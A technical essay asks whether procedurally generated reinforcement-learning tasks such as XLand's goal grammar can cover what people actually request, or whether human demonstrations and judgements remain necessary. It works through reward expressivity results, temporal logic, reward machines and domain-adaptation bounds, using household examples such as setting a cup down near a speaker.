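# Can Procedurally Generated Task Diversity Replace Human Feedback?

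## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes an environment, which can be a board game, a robot's workshop or a simulated house. It chooses actions and from time to time receives a number called a reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. An agent usually needs many attempts to learn anything, so much of this work happens in simulation, where somebody has to decide what the agent should attempt and what should earn the reward.

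Tasks for such an agent can come from a program or from people. A program can generate millions of worlds and goals, each with an automatic test of success. People can give the agent instructions, demonstrate how they would carry them out, and judge the result. Once the program exists, generating more tasks takes little effort, while every human contribution takes somebody's time. The question is whether a large enough space of generated tasks would contain what people actually ask for, or whether gaps would remain that only human instructions, demonstrations and judgements can fill.

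### A cup, a reward and a check

Rewards for everyday behaviour are hard to program, even for a request as simple as "Set a cup down near me." *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues, 2022) uses almost the same example to explain why. There are many ways to word the request and many ways to satisfy it. The colour of the cup should not affect whether the helper has succeeded, and "near" has no fixed meaning.

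A reward function is the rule that turns a situation into a number. For the cup, a programmer working in a simulated house might write:

r = 1 if near(cup, speaker) and on(cup, surface) and not holding(agent, cup); otherwise r = 0.

Each component is an atomic predicate, a basic true-or-false statement about the simulated world. The available predicates and the rules for combining them make up a goal grammar, the formal language in which a generator writes goals. Someone must choose a distance, say one metre, before a program can evaluate near(cup, speaker). The check is then fast and consistent and takes little compute. But it passes a cup on the floor behind the speaker's chair, where she will kick it over, and fails one on the table at 1.1 metres that she could reach without getting up. A scripted task is one whose instruction and success check are both programs like this one.

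Procedural generation means producing many worlds, goals or instructions by algorithm instead of by hand. The best-known relevant example is XLand, a simulated 3D environment that Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues built at DeepMind and described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Their algorithm lays out terrain, scatters objects of four shapes and three colours, and composes a goal for each player from relations such as being near, on, seeing or holding. A player earns a reward of 1 at every time step in which its goal is met and 0 otherwise, and the agent learns to maximise the expected total, with later steps counting slightly less. One such goal, near(purple sphere, opponent), has the same form as the cup request, with a sphere in place of the cup and another player in place of the speaker.

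Human feedback here means any training signal from people: requests, demonstrations, or judgements of success and preference. Many papers use the term only for judgements. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team collected all of these in a simulated house through a game in which a setter makes requests and a solver carries them out. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), the team gave each human setter one of 24 base prompts, such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", and let them look round the room and type their own request. The 610,608 recorded episodes contain 320,144 different setter utterances. Behavioural cloning then trains a policy to imitate the solvers' recorded actions. Human judgements are used to train a reward model, a network that scores behaviour in place of the scripted check.

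### What people supply

When people ask for a cup and react to what they get, they contribute at least three separate things. They determine which requests come up and how often, they determine what counts as fulfilling a request, and they prefer some ways of fulfilling it to others. A generator might do well on one of these and badly on another.

The request distribution is the set of things people ask of an agent, each weighted by how often they ask it. A generator with the right vocabulary can produce both "set a cup down near me" and "balance the cup on the purple pyramid while facing away from me", but how often it produces each depends on its sampling rule. How often people make each request is a fact about their lives, and generating more goals can't reveal it. A designer could observe people and tune the generator to match, but then the proportions would come from people. These proportions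 matter because a finite training budget keeps an agent from handling every request equally well.

Human-written data can miss the request distribution too. The Interactive Agents Team used prompts to control the proportions of words, skills and kinds of interaction, and only a small fraction of its 2020 data came from free play. The team's follow-up paper, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), explains that unguided play might collapse into a few characteristic patterns. The wording and intent of the setters' requests are therefore human, but the researchers partly determined the mix of topics.

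A standard for judging whether an instruction has been fulfilled is harder to generate. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* describes an episode in which a setter, looking at a red toy aeroplane, asked the solver to "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver lifted a blue keyboard it found beside the table, and the episode was counted as a success. A script that checked for the aeroplane would have returned 0, and one that accepted any object beside the table would have returned 1. Both are easy to write, but which is right depends on what the person asking would accept, and adding tasks does not settle that. If every generated task uses the same one-metre rule for "near", an agent will learn only that rule, even from ten billion worlds. If a designer varied the distance from task to task, the agent might usefully learn that "near" can mean different distances, but it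 would still need some evidence from the speaker about which one she has in mind.

This problem is much smaller for some requests than for others. A person and a program are unlikely to disagree about whether a lamp is on or whether a sum comes to 42.

The script above also ignores how the agent puts the cup down, so it rewards both lowering it gently with the handle towards the speaker and dropping it from a hand's breadth above the table. A programmer can add penalties for noise, delay or breakage, and a good physics simulation will produce the breakages without further human effort. A generator can therefore provide plenty of practice in careful handling, but somebody still has to specify how much delay a particular person would accept in exchange for more care.

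### Three senses of coverage

Coverage is how much of the request distribution a task space includes, and people who argue about it often mean different things by the term. In what follows, p(x) is the share of all requests that are of kind x, so the shares add up to 1.

In one sense, a task space covers a request if it can state it, meaning that the goal grammar contains a goal whose check agrees with the asker's own verdict. The sum of p(x) over all such requests is the share of real demand that the grammar can express. XLand's grammar has no term for a cup, so the literal request adds nothing to that share, even if a sphere would be an acceptable substitute.

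The generator may rarely produce a request even if the grammar can state it. If it produces x with probability g(x) and training draws N tasks, the agent sees x about N·g(x) times. Suppose a generator draws evenly from a million goals and training uses 100,000 tasks. Each goal then appears 0.1 times on average, so the agent never sees most of them. Enlarging the space makes each goal appear even less often, unless training grows with it or the generator favours goals that matter.

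Finally, coverage can mean what matters to a user, which is whether the trained agent does what she asked. If a(x) is the probability that the agent fulfils request x to the user's satisfaction, this coverage is Σ p(x)·a(x), the success rate over real requests. It can be higher than the generator's coverage because agents generalise. The XLand agent, for example, could play hide and seek, which its designers had kept out of training. It can also be lower, since an agent that has set down ten thousand generated cups may fail when somebody says "could you pop my tea over here".

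Stooke and colleagues use "coverage" more narrowly, to ask whether the agent reaches a rewarding state at least once in every test task. Because the test tasks belong to XLand and one rewarded moment in each is enough, a perfect result would be compatible with any value of Σ p(x)·a(x) for a household.

### The positions

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) made the most ambitious case for generating training environments. The title is short for "AI-generating algorithms", meaning algorithms that would themselves learn how to produce general artificial intelligence. Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, argued that researchers in machine learning first build a component by hand, and that a learned version overtakes it once there is enough data and computation, as happened in computer vision from about 2012. He expects the same to happen with training environments. He argues that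 writing each one by hand, and working out the order in which an agent should meet them, would be slow, expensive and limited by the designers' understanding, so an algorithm should generate them, including the reward functions that define success in them. He cites biological evolution as proof that an open-ended process of this kind can produce general intelligence.

However, evolution did not have to produce anything that follows instructions. Clune acknowledges this problem, calling it a "major open question" how to keep the generator to environments that interest people or help solve real problems. He suggests that a general intelligence and its makers could presumably learn to communicate. Designers could also restrict the generator to worlds with familiar physics, or connect it to the internet so that its tasks include imitating people in online videos and solving textbook problems.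 Connecting it to the internet would reintroduce human demonstrations when the algorithm chooses its tasks.

The XLand team made a more modest argument. They objected that agents could play only the games they had trained on, and could fail completely if the goal changed at test time. To address this, they built a vast, smoothly varying task space and a training process that keeps changing the tasks as the agent improves. DeepMind (2021) announced the work as first steps towards an agent that plays many games "without needing human interaction data". The claim concerns games composed of XLand's predicates, and the agent received its goals in that form, so following requests in a person's own words would be a further step.

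David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, belong only partly in the same camp. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human judgement limits an agent because raters cannot reward a strategy whose merit they fail to see. They want rewards grounded in consequences. In the cup example, a rater who approves the placement from a video is prejudging it, while the speaker who reaches out, finds the cup and drinks is reporting a consequence. Her report is still human feedback in the broad sense, and Silver and Sutton explicitly accept such reports as grounded rewards. They also doubt fixed generators, because an improving agent will soon outgrow any static procedure for making synthetic data. In their account, the earlier successes of reinforcement learning in simulators were on closed problems with exact rewards and never extended to open-ended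 problems whose rewards seem ill-defined.

The Interactive Agents Team, working at the same company and in the same years as the XLand project, took the opposite view on where goals and rewards should come from. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* states that programming reward functions for the team's simulated house "is not feasible", because the possible interactions are too many and too unpredictable and because satisfaction is often ambiguous or subjective. The team also did not think researchers could write template scripts varied enough to span natural behaviour. The disagreement concerns goals and success checks, since both projects generated their worlds by algorithm. The team's house, for example, has randomised rooms, furniture and objects.

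The team also argued for collecting demonstrations before judgements. An untrained agent almost always fails, so almost every verdict on it is the same and teaches it little. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* points out that the entropy of a verdict limits how much it can reveal about behaviour. With one success in 1,000 attempts, the limit is about 0.011 bits per yes-or-no judgement, compared with one bit when the agent succeeds half the time. Imitation makes the agent competent enough for human judgement to be informative. This argument is convincing, but it shows only that competence has to come first. Scripted practice could perhaps teach grasping, carrying and finding one's way. The way people respond to a vague request would be hard to teach this way, and that is much of what the team wanted from its demonstrations. When Abramson and colleagues later trained agents on scripted rewards,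 those agents struggled with people, but the scripts covered only six tasks, so this was hardly a test of diversity on XLand's scale.

An intermediate view is that generation can supply skills while people supply meaning and priorities. Silver and Sutton sketch a version in which a neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs the reward. The network would choose and combine measurable signals to suit the user's goal, and the user's expressions of satisfaction would correct it over time, so that, they write, "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning." They illustrate the proportions with AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more. But a formal proving system can determine whether a proof is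 valid, and no comparable check exists for the cup. How much human data ordinary requests would need is an empirical question, and the essay gives no figure. The view also assumes that generated practice has already taught the distinctions people will later want to draw. If no generated task ever rewarded setting things down quietly, a few words of complaint from the speaker may do little to correct the agent.

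Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this dispute. Theory can establish which goals a grammar can express. Experiments in generated worlds measure success on held-out tasks (those kept out of training), but these tasks usually still come from the designers. Tests on human wording isolate the effect of moving from templates to natural phrasing, and direct comparisons judged by people come closest to measuring fulfilment. Agents that play many video games, such as Google DeepMind's SIMA and SIMA 2, often appear on lists of scripted-task agents, but their makers trained them mainly on human play and human instructions, so their successes cannot be credited to scripted tasks alone. Audits of pretrained models trace the human data that enters less visibly, through pretraining. Work on language models can compare training on automatically checkable tasks with training on users'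 requests, and usage records give some estimate of p(x), the one quantity that no experiment in a simulator can provide.

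## Theory: which human requests a formal goal language can state

If a goal language cannot express a request, that request never comes up in training, however many tasks the generator produces. XLand is a good test case because Stooke and colleagues published its whole goal language, including every atomic predicate.

### XLand's goal grammar

The grammar has four relations, and a short geometric test decides whether each one holds:

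- near(a, b): the surfaces of a and b are at most one metre apart. For comparison, a player's avatar is 1.65 metres tall.
- on(a, b): the player or object a touches the top of a floor of colour b.
- see(a, b): b appears in player a's field of view. If a is an object, the straight line from its centre of mass to b's must be unobstructed.
- hold(a, b): player a is carrying object b.

XLand's objects are cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. Slabs never appear in goals, which leaves nine objects, and the players appear as "me" and "opponent". Combining these with the six floor colours in the published list gives 212 atomic predicates: 18 use hold, 54 use near, 74 use see and 66 use on. A goal can also contain the negation of any of them.

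A goal is a set of options joined by "or", and each option is a set of predicates joined by "and". One example from Stooke and colleagues has two options:

g = (hold(me, purple sphere) and near(me, yellow sphere)) or (near(me, yellow sphere) and see(me, opponent) and not hold(opponent, yellow sphere)).

The reward for a goal g in a state s is

r_g(s) = max_i min_j φ_ij(s),

where φ_ij(s) is 1 if the j-th predicate of the i-th option is true in s, and 0 if it is false. The minimum over an option is 1 only if all its predicates are true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option has passed. Suppose the player stands empty-handed beside the yellow sphere and can see the opponent, who is empty-handed too. The first option scores min(0, 1) = 0, the second scores min(1, 1, 1) = 1, and the reward is 1. If the opponent then picks up the yellow sphere, the second option drops to min(1, 1, 0) = 0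 and the reward stops.

The simulator repeats this test at each of the 900 time steps in a two-minute episode, so "Bring me the sphere" becomes something like "keep the sphere beside me for as much of the two minutes as you can". Later rewards are discounted by 1% per step, so a reward a minute away counts only about 1% as much as an immediate one, which gives the agent good reason to hurry. But XLand's goals are always conditions to maintain, so they don't match the many household requests that are jobs to finish.

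### Counting the goals

Goals that look different can be equivalent. "See a purple sphere or don't see a purple sphere" and "hold a yellow cube or don't hold a yellow cube" both pay out all the time. Stooke and colleagues therefore count distinct reward functions. Let n_a be the number of atomic predicates including negations, n_c the number of predicates in each option, n_o the number of options and n the number of players, and let C(m, k) be the number of ways to choose k things from m. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the number of games:

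N ≥ (1/n!) · [ (1/n_o!) · ∏ C(n_a/2 − i·n_c, n_c) · 2^n_c ]^n, where the product runs over i = 1, …, n_o.

The bound counts only goals that never use a predicate twice. For each option, the designer chooses n_c predicates from those still unused and decides whether to negate each one, which gives the factor 2^n_c. The count is divided by n_o! because the order of the options does not matter. It is then raised to the power n because each of the n players gets a goal, and divided by n! because it does not matter which player has which goal.

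For about 200 atomic predicates and three options of three predicates each, Stooke and colleagues report more than 10^18 goals and more than 10^37 two-player games. The formula supports this if the negations come on top of the 200, as they do in the published list. With 212 predicates and their 212 negations, the number of goals is at least

(1,499,784 × 1,435,820 × 1,373,701 × 8³) / 3! ≈ 2.5 × 10^20,

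and squaring this and halving it gives about 3 × 10^40 two-player games. If the 200 already included the negations, the bound would be only about 2 × 10^17 goals and 2 × 10^34 games.

The theorem also assumes that each predicate can be true or false independently of the others, which is generous because a player holding a sphere can usually see it too. The team evaluated its agents on games from a much smaller set, because all the goals in one of those games together use at most six different predicates. There are about 1.2 × 10^11 ways to pick six predicates from 212 and about 1.6 × 10^14 ways to write two goals with them, so there are at most about 2 × 10^25 such two-player games.

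That number is still enormous, but it doesn't show how many human requests the goals can state. Every goal depends on the same 212 true-or-false answers. If two situations agree on all 212, every goal in XLand gives the same reward in both, however many goals there are. Whether the agent lowers a sphere carefully to the speaker's feet or drops it there, the sphere ends up in the same place, so no XLand goal can reward one delivery over the other once the sphere has come to rest. Longer goals would not help, because "or" over "and" can already express any Boolean formula, meaning any choice of which combinations of answers to reward. To tell the two deliveries apart, the designers would need to add a new predicate or some memory of earlier events.

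### Translating everyday requests

Some requests translate easily into the grammar. "Bring me a sphere, I don't mind which colour" becomes `near(purple sphere, opponent) or near(yellow sphere, opponent) or near(black sphere, opponent)`, with the speaker as the opponent. Other simple requests can't be translated. "Come here" would need `near(me, opponent)`, which isn't in the list of predicates because `near` always involves at least one object. "Put the cube on the pyramid" fails because `on` accepts only floors as its second term. These two gaps are specific to one version of XLand, and Stooke and colleagues point out that they could easily extend the list. The eight requests below test the grammar in other ways.

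A reward that depends only on the current state cannot express the request "Take the yellow sphere to the white floor, then to the blue floor," because a sphere on the blue floor looks the same whether or not it has been to the white one. Joining the two conditions with "and" would require the sphere to be on both floors at once, and joining them with "or" would reward an agent that takes it straight to the blue floor.

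**"Put exactly two of the spheres on the white floor."** The goal language can state this request. If P, Y and B mean that the purple, yellow and black spheres are on the white floor, the goal is (P and Y and not B) or (P and not Y and B) or (not P and Y and B), which exactly fills three options of three predicates each. Writing out the combinations soon becomes impractical, since "exactly four of the nine objects" takes 126 options of nine predicates each. "Go to the white floor twice" can't be written at any length, because it requires counting events and the state doesn't record the first visit.

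The goal language cannot express **"Put the sphere down gently"** because it has no predicate for speed or force. The simulator does have this information, since its state includes the velocity of every object and the agent senses the force on whatever it is holding.

The grammar can state many arrangements that somebody might call tidy, such as all three cubes on the white floor, but a person first has to choose which one "tidy up" means. The designers made the same kind of choice when they set "near" at one metre.

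Suppose the agent has brought the purple sphere, and the speaker, who wanted the yellow one, says "No, the other one." The goal she means, near(yellow sphere, opponent), is among the simplest in XLand. But the state contains no record of what anybody has said, so nothing connects her words to the yellow sphere.

An XLand agent cannot answer the question "What colour is the sphere behind the ramp?" because it can only move, look around, grab things and use a gadget. A designer could have it fetch an object of the matching colour, but that would be a different and much slower task.

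Success at the request "Move the cube so that I can get past" depends on what the speaker would be able to do next. Stooke and colleagues measure how hard the terrain is to navigate by calculating which parts of a world a player can reach from which others. But this calculation leaves out movable objects such as the cube, and goals cannot refer to its results anyway.

The grammar can state "Bring me the yellow sphere", but the speaker probably also means "without knocking my things off the ledge" and "without making me disappear". The latter can really happen in XLand, where one gadget removes a player from the world for three seconds. A designer can add a negated predicate for each limit she thinks of, provided the vocabulary covers it. A catch-all such as "and leave everything else as it was" needs a record of the earlier state.

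These failures need different repairs. The sequence, the repeated visit and the catch-all need memory. "Gently" and "so that I can get past" need new predicates, the question needs an agent that can speak, and "the other one" needs a record of the conversation. For "tidy", the grammar can already express many candidate goals, and only a reason to prefer one is missing. The translations show only that such requests exist, so measuring how common each kind is would take usage records.

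### What no Markov reward can express

XLand's reward is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state or, in the more general definition, on the latest step from one state to the next. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume Markovian rewards. A well-known conjecture in the field, the reward hypothesis, is that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of some numerical reward.

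*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies this question by imagining a designer, Alice, who wants an agent, Bob, to do something. The paper separates Alice's task from the signal that would convey it to Bob. A task could be a set of acceptable policies (a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state), an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of trajectories, which are records of states and actions. For each kind of task, the paper proves that some instances cannot be captured by any Markov reward.

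Their main example has the structure "one or the other, but not both", which can easily be turned into a request. Suppose Ann and Ben are twins, and their father says, "Give one of them a purple hat and the other a yellow hat, I don't mind which way round." The agent meets Ann first and then Ben, and its state records only which child is in front of it. Let a_P and a_Y be the rewards for giving Ann a purple or a yellow hat, and b_P and b_Y the corresponding rewards for Ben, with any discount included. The two acceptable outcomes earn a_P + b_Y and a_Y + b_P, and the two unacceptable ones, with matching hats, earn a_P + b_P and a_Y + b_Y.

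If both acceptable outcomes earned more than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable outcomes would also have the larger total. But both totals equal a_P + a_Y + b_P + b_Y, so this is impossible. Any Markov reward that makes both mixed pairs optimal makes the matching pairs optimal too. For a similar reason, a Markov reward can't express "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position, because the right step depends on earlier steps.

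Such failures also occur in randomly generated cases. Abel and colleagues built small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These shares don't apply to household requests, because random sets of policies don't resemble a sample of human requests.

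Another theorem in the same paper shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, even if the environments share the same states and actions. Alice would therefore need to know which environment Bob will be in before choosing a reward. A procedural generator that attaches one goal formula to thousands of worlds relies on the formula expressing the intended task in each of them.

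A simple solution to the hat problem is to include the colour of Ann's hat in the state. The agent can then earn 1 for giving Ben the other colour and 0 for giving him the same one. Michael Bowling and colleagues make this kind of reply in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), citing later work that resolves a counterexample by constructing a better set of states. They also object to another counterexample, in which Alice prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state Bob never reaches. It seems reasonable not to count her preference against rewards, since nobody watching Bob could tell the policies apart.

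So the impossibility results mainly show that a designer who fixes the state before looking for a reward may find that no reward expresses the task. Some tasks are harder to express. Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), derive exact conditions for when a Markov reward can express several classes of objective, where Abel and colleagues had given only counterexamples. The tasks that a Markov reward can fail to express involve several objectives at once, attitudes to risk, or what could happen rather than what does. "So that I can get past" looks like a request of this last type.

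### Richer goal languages

Designers can also keep the state as it is and use a language that describes whole episodes. Linear temporal logic adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not": next, always, eventually and until. The trip across two floors becomes

eventually (on(yellow sphere, white floor) and eventually on(yellow sphere, blue floor)).

The request "Don't let it touch the white floor", said of a yellow sphere, becomes the formula `always not on(yellow sphere, white floor)`. A formula is either true or false of a whole trajectory, and a policy's score is the probability that its trajectory makes the formula true.

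Because its verdict is all-or-nothing, temporal logic cannot strictly rank three policies when neither the policies nor the environment involves chance (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023, *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*). Suppose one agent delivers the sphere in ten seconds, another takes a minute and a third never delivers it. Each scores either 0 or 1, so at least two must tie. XLand's much simpler reward ranks all three correctly, because earlier delivery earns more reward.

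A reward machine combines numerical rewards with memory. It has a small set of internal states and rules for moving between them, and the reward depends on the move it has just made. For "go to the white floor twice", the machine changes state when the agent reaches the white floor, changes again when the agent leaves, and gives the reward when the agent returns. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) describes these machines as having the power of a regular language, which covers sequences, loops and conditionals. A machine with finitely many states can count up to any limit its designer sets in advance but can't keep an unlimited count, a restriction that hardly matters in a two-minute episode.

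Reward machines still can't express every goal that temporal logic can. As Subramani and colleagues explain, a tiny change in a policy can change its score only slightly under a reward machine, but can make it jump under some temporal logic formulas. For example, suppose the goal is "never touch the white floor" and the episode never ends. An agent that never touches the floor scores 1. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of touching it at every step will almost certainly touch it eventually, so it scores 0. Over XLand's 900 steps, the second agent would still succeed about 91% of the time, and the jump would disappear. Some of the differences between these languages therefore matter much less for short, practical tasks than one might expect from the theorems.

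The formalism closest to arbitrary code in this comparison is a function that takes a whole trajectory and returns a number, which includes any program that scores an episode from its log. Such functions can express more than Markov rewards, temporal logic or reward machines, but they can still miss what somebody wants. Suppose the father says, "Keep the chance of breaking the vase below 1 in 100, and beyond that I don't care." A program that scores single episodes can reward an unbroken vase, but then an agent maximising its average score always gains by reducing the risk further, even below 1 in 100. Subramani and colleagues prove this generally for objectives that require a minimum probability of some outcome and are indifferent above it. "Safety first, and speed only to break ties" can be even harder to express, because some orderings of this kind can't be represented by assigning each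 policy a single number. In practice, a large weight on safety would often come close enough.

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives. They counted one as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it could produce every ordering of policies that the other could. Among five of the formalisms, including temporal logic and reward machines, each can express something that the other four cannot. The researchers suspect that the most expressive formalisms are too hard to optimise in general, but they leave the trade-off between expressiveness and ease of optimisation for later work. Their results are for policies that respond only to the current state. Many of the results carry over to agents with memory, such as XLand's, but some don't.

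These limits apply to human feedback too. In a well-known case that Subramani and colleagues mention, researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips by training a reward model on people's judgements, because a backflip is easy to recognise and hard to define. But many reward models score one step at a time, so they can express only Markovian objectives, even when the people judging had the whole episode in mind. Neither a learned nor a scripted reward of this kind can capture a request that needs memory. The expressiveness results are therefore a reason to choose states and reward formats carefully, whether the training signal comes from people or programs, but they aren't by themselves a reason to prefer people.

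### Whether code can state every request

A defender of generated tasks could reply that the whole problem comes from using toy languages. A success check can be any program, so it can test anything computable. This handles much of the translation exercise. A program that reads the episode's log can check the order of events, count visits, compare the room with its starting state, and read the sphere's velocity at landing. If the log contains a transcript, the program can look up which sphere the speaker has already rejected. If the agent can speak, the program can compare the agent's answer with the true colour.

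The reply depends on the simulator representing whatever the request is about. XLand simulates rigid bodies, which don't spill, tear or crack. No program can check "pour me half a glass" there, because there is no liquid to measure. The argument about the 212 predicates applies again on a larger scale, because every program returns the same result for two situations that produce the same log. The designers can add liquids, but somebody first has to realise that people will ask for drinks. It is harder to add whether the speaker is pleased with what she got, because that is a fact about her, and a simulator without a speaker can't represent it. A programmer could add a simulated speaker who reports being pleased under certain conditions, but the check would then measure agreement with the programmer's idea of her.

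Even in a perfect simulator, somebody has to decide which program matches the words. Here are three checks for "tidy up", all of them easy to code:

- objects of the same shape are together;
- nothing is on the white floor;
- everything is where it was this morning.

A child who has sorted all her toys by shape in the middle of the white floor passes the first check and fails the second. She also fails the third unless the toys were arranged that way at the start of the day. No theorem about expressiveness can determine which check is right, because all three are expressible. In Abel and colleagues' terms, the theorems apply once Alice has decided what her task is. The researchers remark that if she defines it by describing a desired situation in ordinary language, a reward may fail to convey it because language and reward operate at very different levels of abstraction.

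A richer language makes this choice harder, because code can express endless versions of "near" where XLand's grammar has only one. Trade-offs such as speed against care also need numerical weights, and Abel and colleagues quote a remark by Michael Littman and others that it is hard to put a meaningful number on how bad it is to scuff a wall or drop a clean fork. The code will run with any number, but choosing a good one requires some knowledge of how much the people in the house mind scuffed walls.

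The best argument on the generator's side is that people may not have to make these choices very often. XLand's designers defined four relations rather than 10^20 separate goals, and a single decision about "near" settled the meaning of 54 predicates and of every goal that contains them. If words kept the same meaning from one request to the next, a few thousand careful definitions might cover a great many requests. That consistency seems plausible for "on", "holding" or "the lamp is lit", but less so for "near", "tidy" and "gently", whose meaning changes with the object, the purpose and the person. To get those right, a programmer would still need examples of what people accept. Those examples would come from people, whether through a survey, the speaker's complaints or a language model that learned them from text.

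## Theory: when a larger task space helps with requests outside it

An agent can sometimes carry out a request that its goal language can't express. For example, an agent that has delivered thousands of spheres would probably satisfy some people who ask it to "bring it gently", because it rarely drops things. We therefore can't judge how useful an agent will be only from what its goal language leaves out. A defender of generated tasks can hope that practice on generated goals will carry over to other requests.

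### Splitting the success rate

Let c be the share of real requests that the goal language can state, s_in the agent's success rate on those requests, and s_out its success rate on all the others. The success rate over all requests, Σ p(x)·a(x), then splits into two parts:

S = c·s_in + (1 − c)·s_out.

The numbers below are invented, and 0.3 is not an estimate of c for any real system.

| Case | c | s_in | s_out | S |
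|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.425 |
| Perfect on stateable requests | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Twice as many requests stateable | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Better on the other requests | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.705 |

Perfecting the agent on goals it can already be given adds only 1.5 percentage points. Doubling c adds much more, but the calculation assumes that the agent does as well on the newly stateable requests as on the old ones, and that the remaining requests are no harder than before. Doubling c also requires new predicates. XLand's generator writes more goals with the same predicates, which barely changes c, so a larger task space of that kind can help much in this example only by raising s_out.

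An agent like XLand's accepts only formulas, so someone would first have to pick the formula nearest to each request outside its task space. An agent that takes instructions in words can at least attempt the request directly.

### Why expressible is not enough

The value of s_in in this formula is an average over what people ask, whereas developers usually measure success over what the generator produces. The two can differ enormously. Let e(x) be the agent's failure rate on request x, and as before let p(x) and g(x) be the probabilities that a person asks for x and that the generator produces it. Then

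Σ p(x)·e(x) = Σ [p(x)/g(x)]·g(x)·e(x) ≤ max[p(x)/g(x)] · Σ g(x)·e(x).

An agent's error on requests is at most its training error times the largest ratio of a task's probability among requests to its probability in training. Training error here means the average error over everything the generator might produce. Suppose "bring me a drink" makes up 20% of requests and 2% of generated tasks, and no other request has a higher ratio. That ratio is 10, so an agent with a training error of 1% fails at most 10% of requests.

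Now suppose that people make a thousand common requests equally often, and that the generator draws uniformly from 10^18 goals that include all of them. Each request has a probability of 10^-3 in use and 10^-18 in training, so the ratio is 10^15. With a training error of 1%, the bound is 10^13, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

A sharper calculation from the same quantities wouldn't help. An agent that fails all thousand requests and succeeds at everything else has a training error of 10^-15, and multiplying this by 10^15 gives its error on requests, which is 1. A test on a million randomly drawn goals would have about one chance in a billion of including any of those requests. Enlarging the space weakens the guarantee, because the ratio would be only 1,000 if there were a million goals instead of 10^18.

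The designer could fix this by drawing half of all training tasks from the thousand common requests, which would reduce the ratio to 2, but she would have to learn from people which requests those are.

### When scripts and people apply different standards

The ratio bound assumes that the script and the person asking agree about what counts as success, and it is infinite unless the generator can produce every request people make. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) gives the standard result for learning in one setting and working in another, which relaxes both conditions. The result covers yes-or-no classifiers, so it applies directly to a learned success check and only by analogy to an agent that acts.

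Take a network that looks at a scene and decides whether the cup is near the speaker. Its training scenes, the source domain, come from a simulator and carry labels from the one-metre script. The scenes it will face, the target domain, come from homes, and the speakers' own verdicts are the correct labels. For any classifier h in the class H that the learner can choose from,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(D_S, D_T) + λ.

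Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates on simulated scenes and in homes, and D_S and D_T are the two distributions of scenes. The divergence d, which Ben-David and colleagues write with the subscript HΔH, measures how different the two distributions are for classifiers in H. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some fraction of simulated scenes and some fraction of real ones, and ½·d is the largest gap between those fractions for any pair. The term λ is the lowest sum of the two error rates that a single classifier in H can achieve.

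Generating more scenes of the same kind can reduce ε_S, and making them more like real homes can reduce d. Researchers can estimate d without human judgments, roughly by training a classifier to tell simulated scenes from real ones. If the classifier is highly accurate, d is large.

More scripted labels cannot reduce λ. Suppose the simulated scenes are indistinguishable from real ones, so that d is 0, but speakers disagree with the one-metre rule in 20% of scenes. In each of those scenes, a classifier must be wrong by one standard or the other, so its two error rates add up to at least 0.2. A network that has learned the script perfectly is wrong by the speakers' standard 20% of the time.

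This is an upper bound, so a large value doesn't prove that a particular classifier will fail. But Ben-David and colleagues point out that when λ is large, no classifier in the class does well in both domains, so there is little hope of finding a good one for the target by training on the source alone.

They also analyse what happens when a few human labels are added. Suppose the learner minimises a weighted error, α·ε_T + (1 − α)·ε_S, with weight α on the human-labelled scenes. This differs from the error that matters, ε_T, by at most (1 − α)·(½·d + λ). If ½·d + λ is 0.2 and α is 0.75, the difference is at most 0.05. But a high α relies heavily on a small human sample, which is noisy. In an experiment on classifying sentiment, intermediate weights did better than using either source alone or counting every example equally. This fits the intermediate view that a little human data can direct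 a lot of generated practice.

*Domain adaptation* (2012) examines when a sample from a different distribution can replace one from the target distribution. It proves that, even under favourable assumptions, any learner that must choose its classifier from a predefined class needs some data from the target distribution.

### The argument from composition

These bounds allow for the worst case, and a defender of generated tasks can reasonably object that trained networks are not the worst case. It would be very strange for an agent to succeed at nearly all of 10^18 goals but fail at exactly the thousand that people want, because those thousand are made of the same parts as the rest. With 20 verbs, 1,000 objects and 50 places, a generator can make a million instructions from 1,070 words. A network that learns each word and how words combine doesn't need to train on most of them.

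This could raise s_out too. "Take the yellow sphere to the white floor, then to the blue floor" lies outside XLand's grammar, but an agent that can reach either floor only has to learn what "then" means. If diverse practice makes agents good at combining familiar parts in new ways, every increase in diversity should help with some requests that nobody thought to generate.

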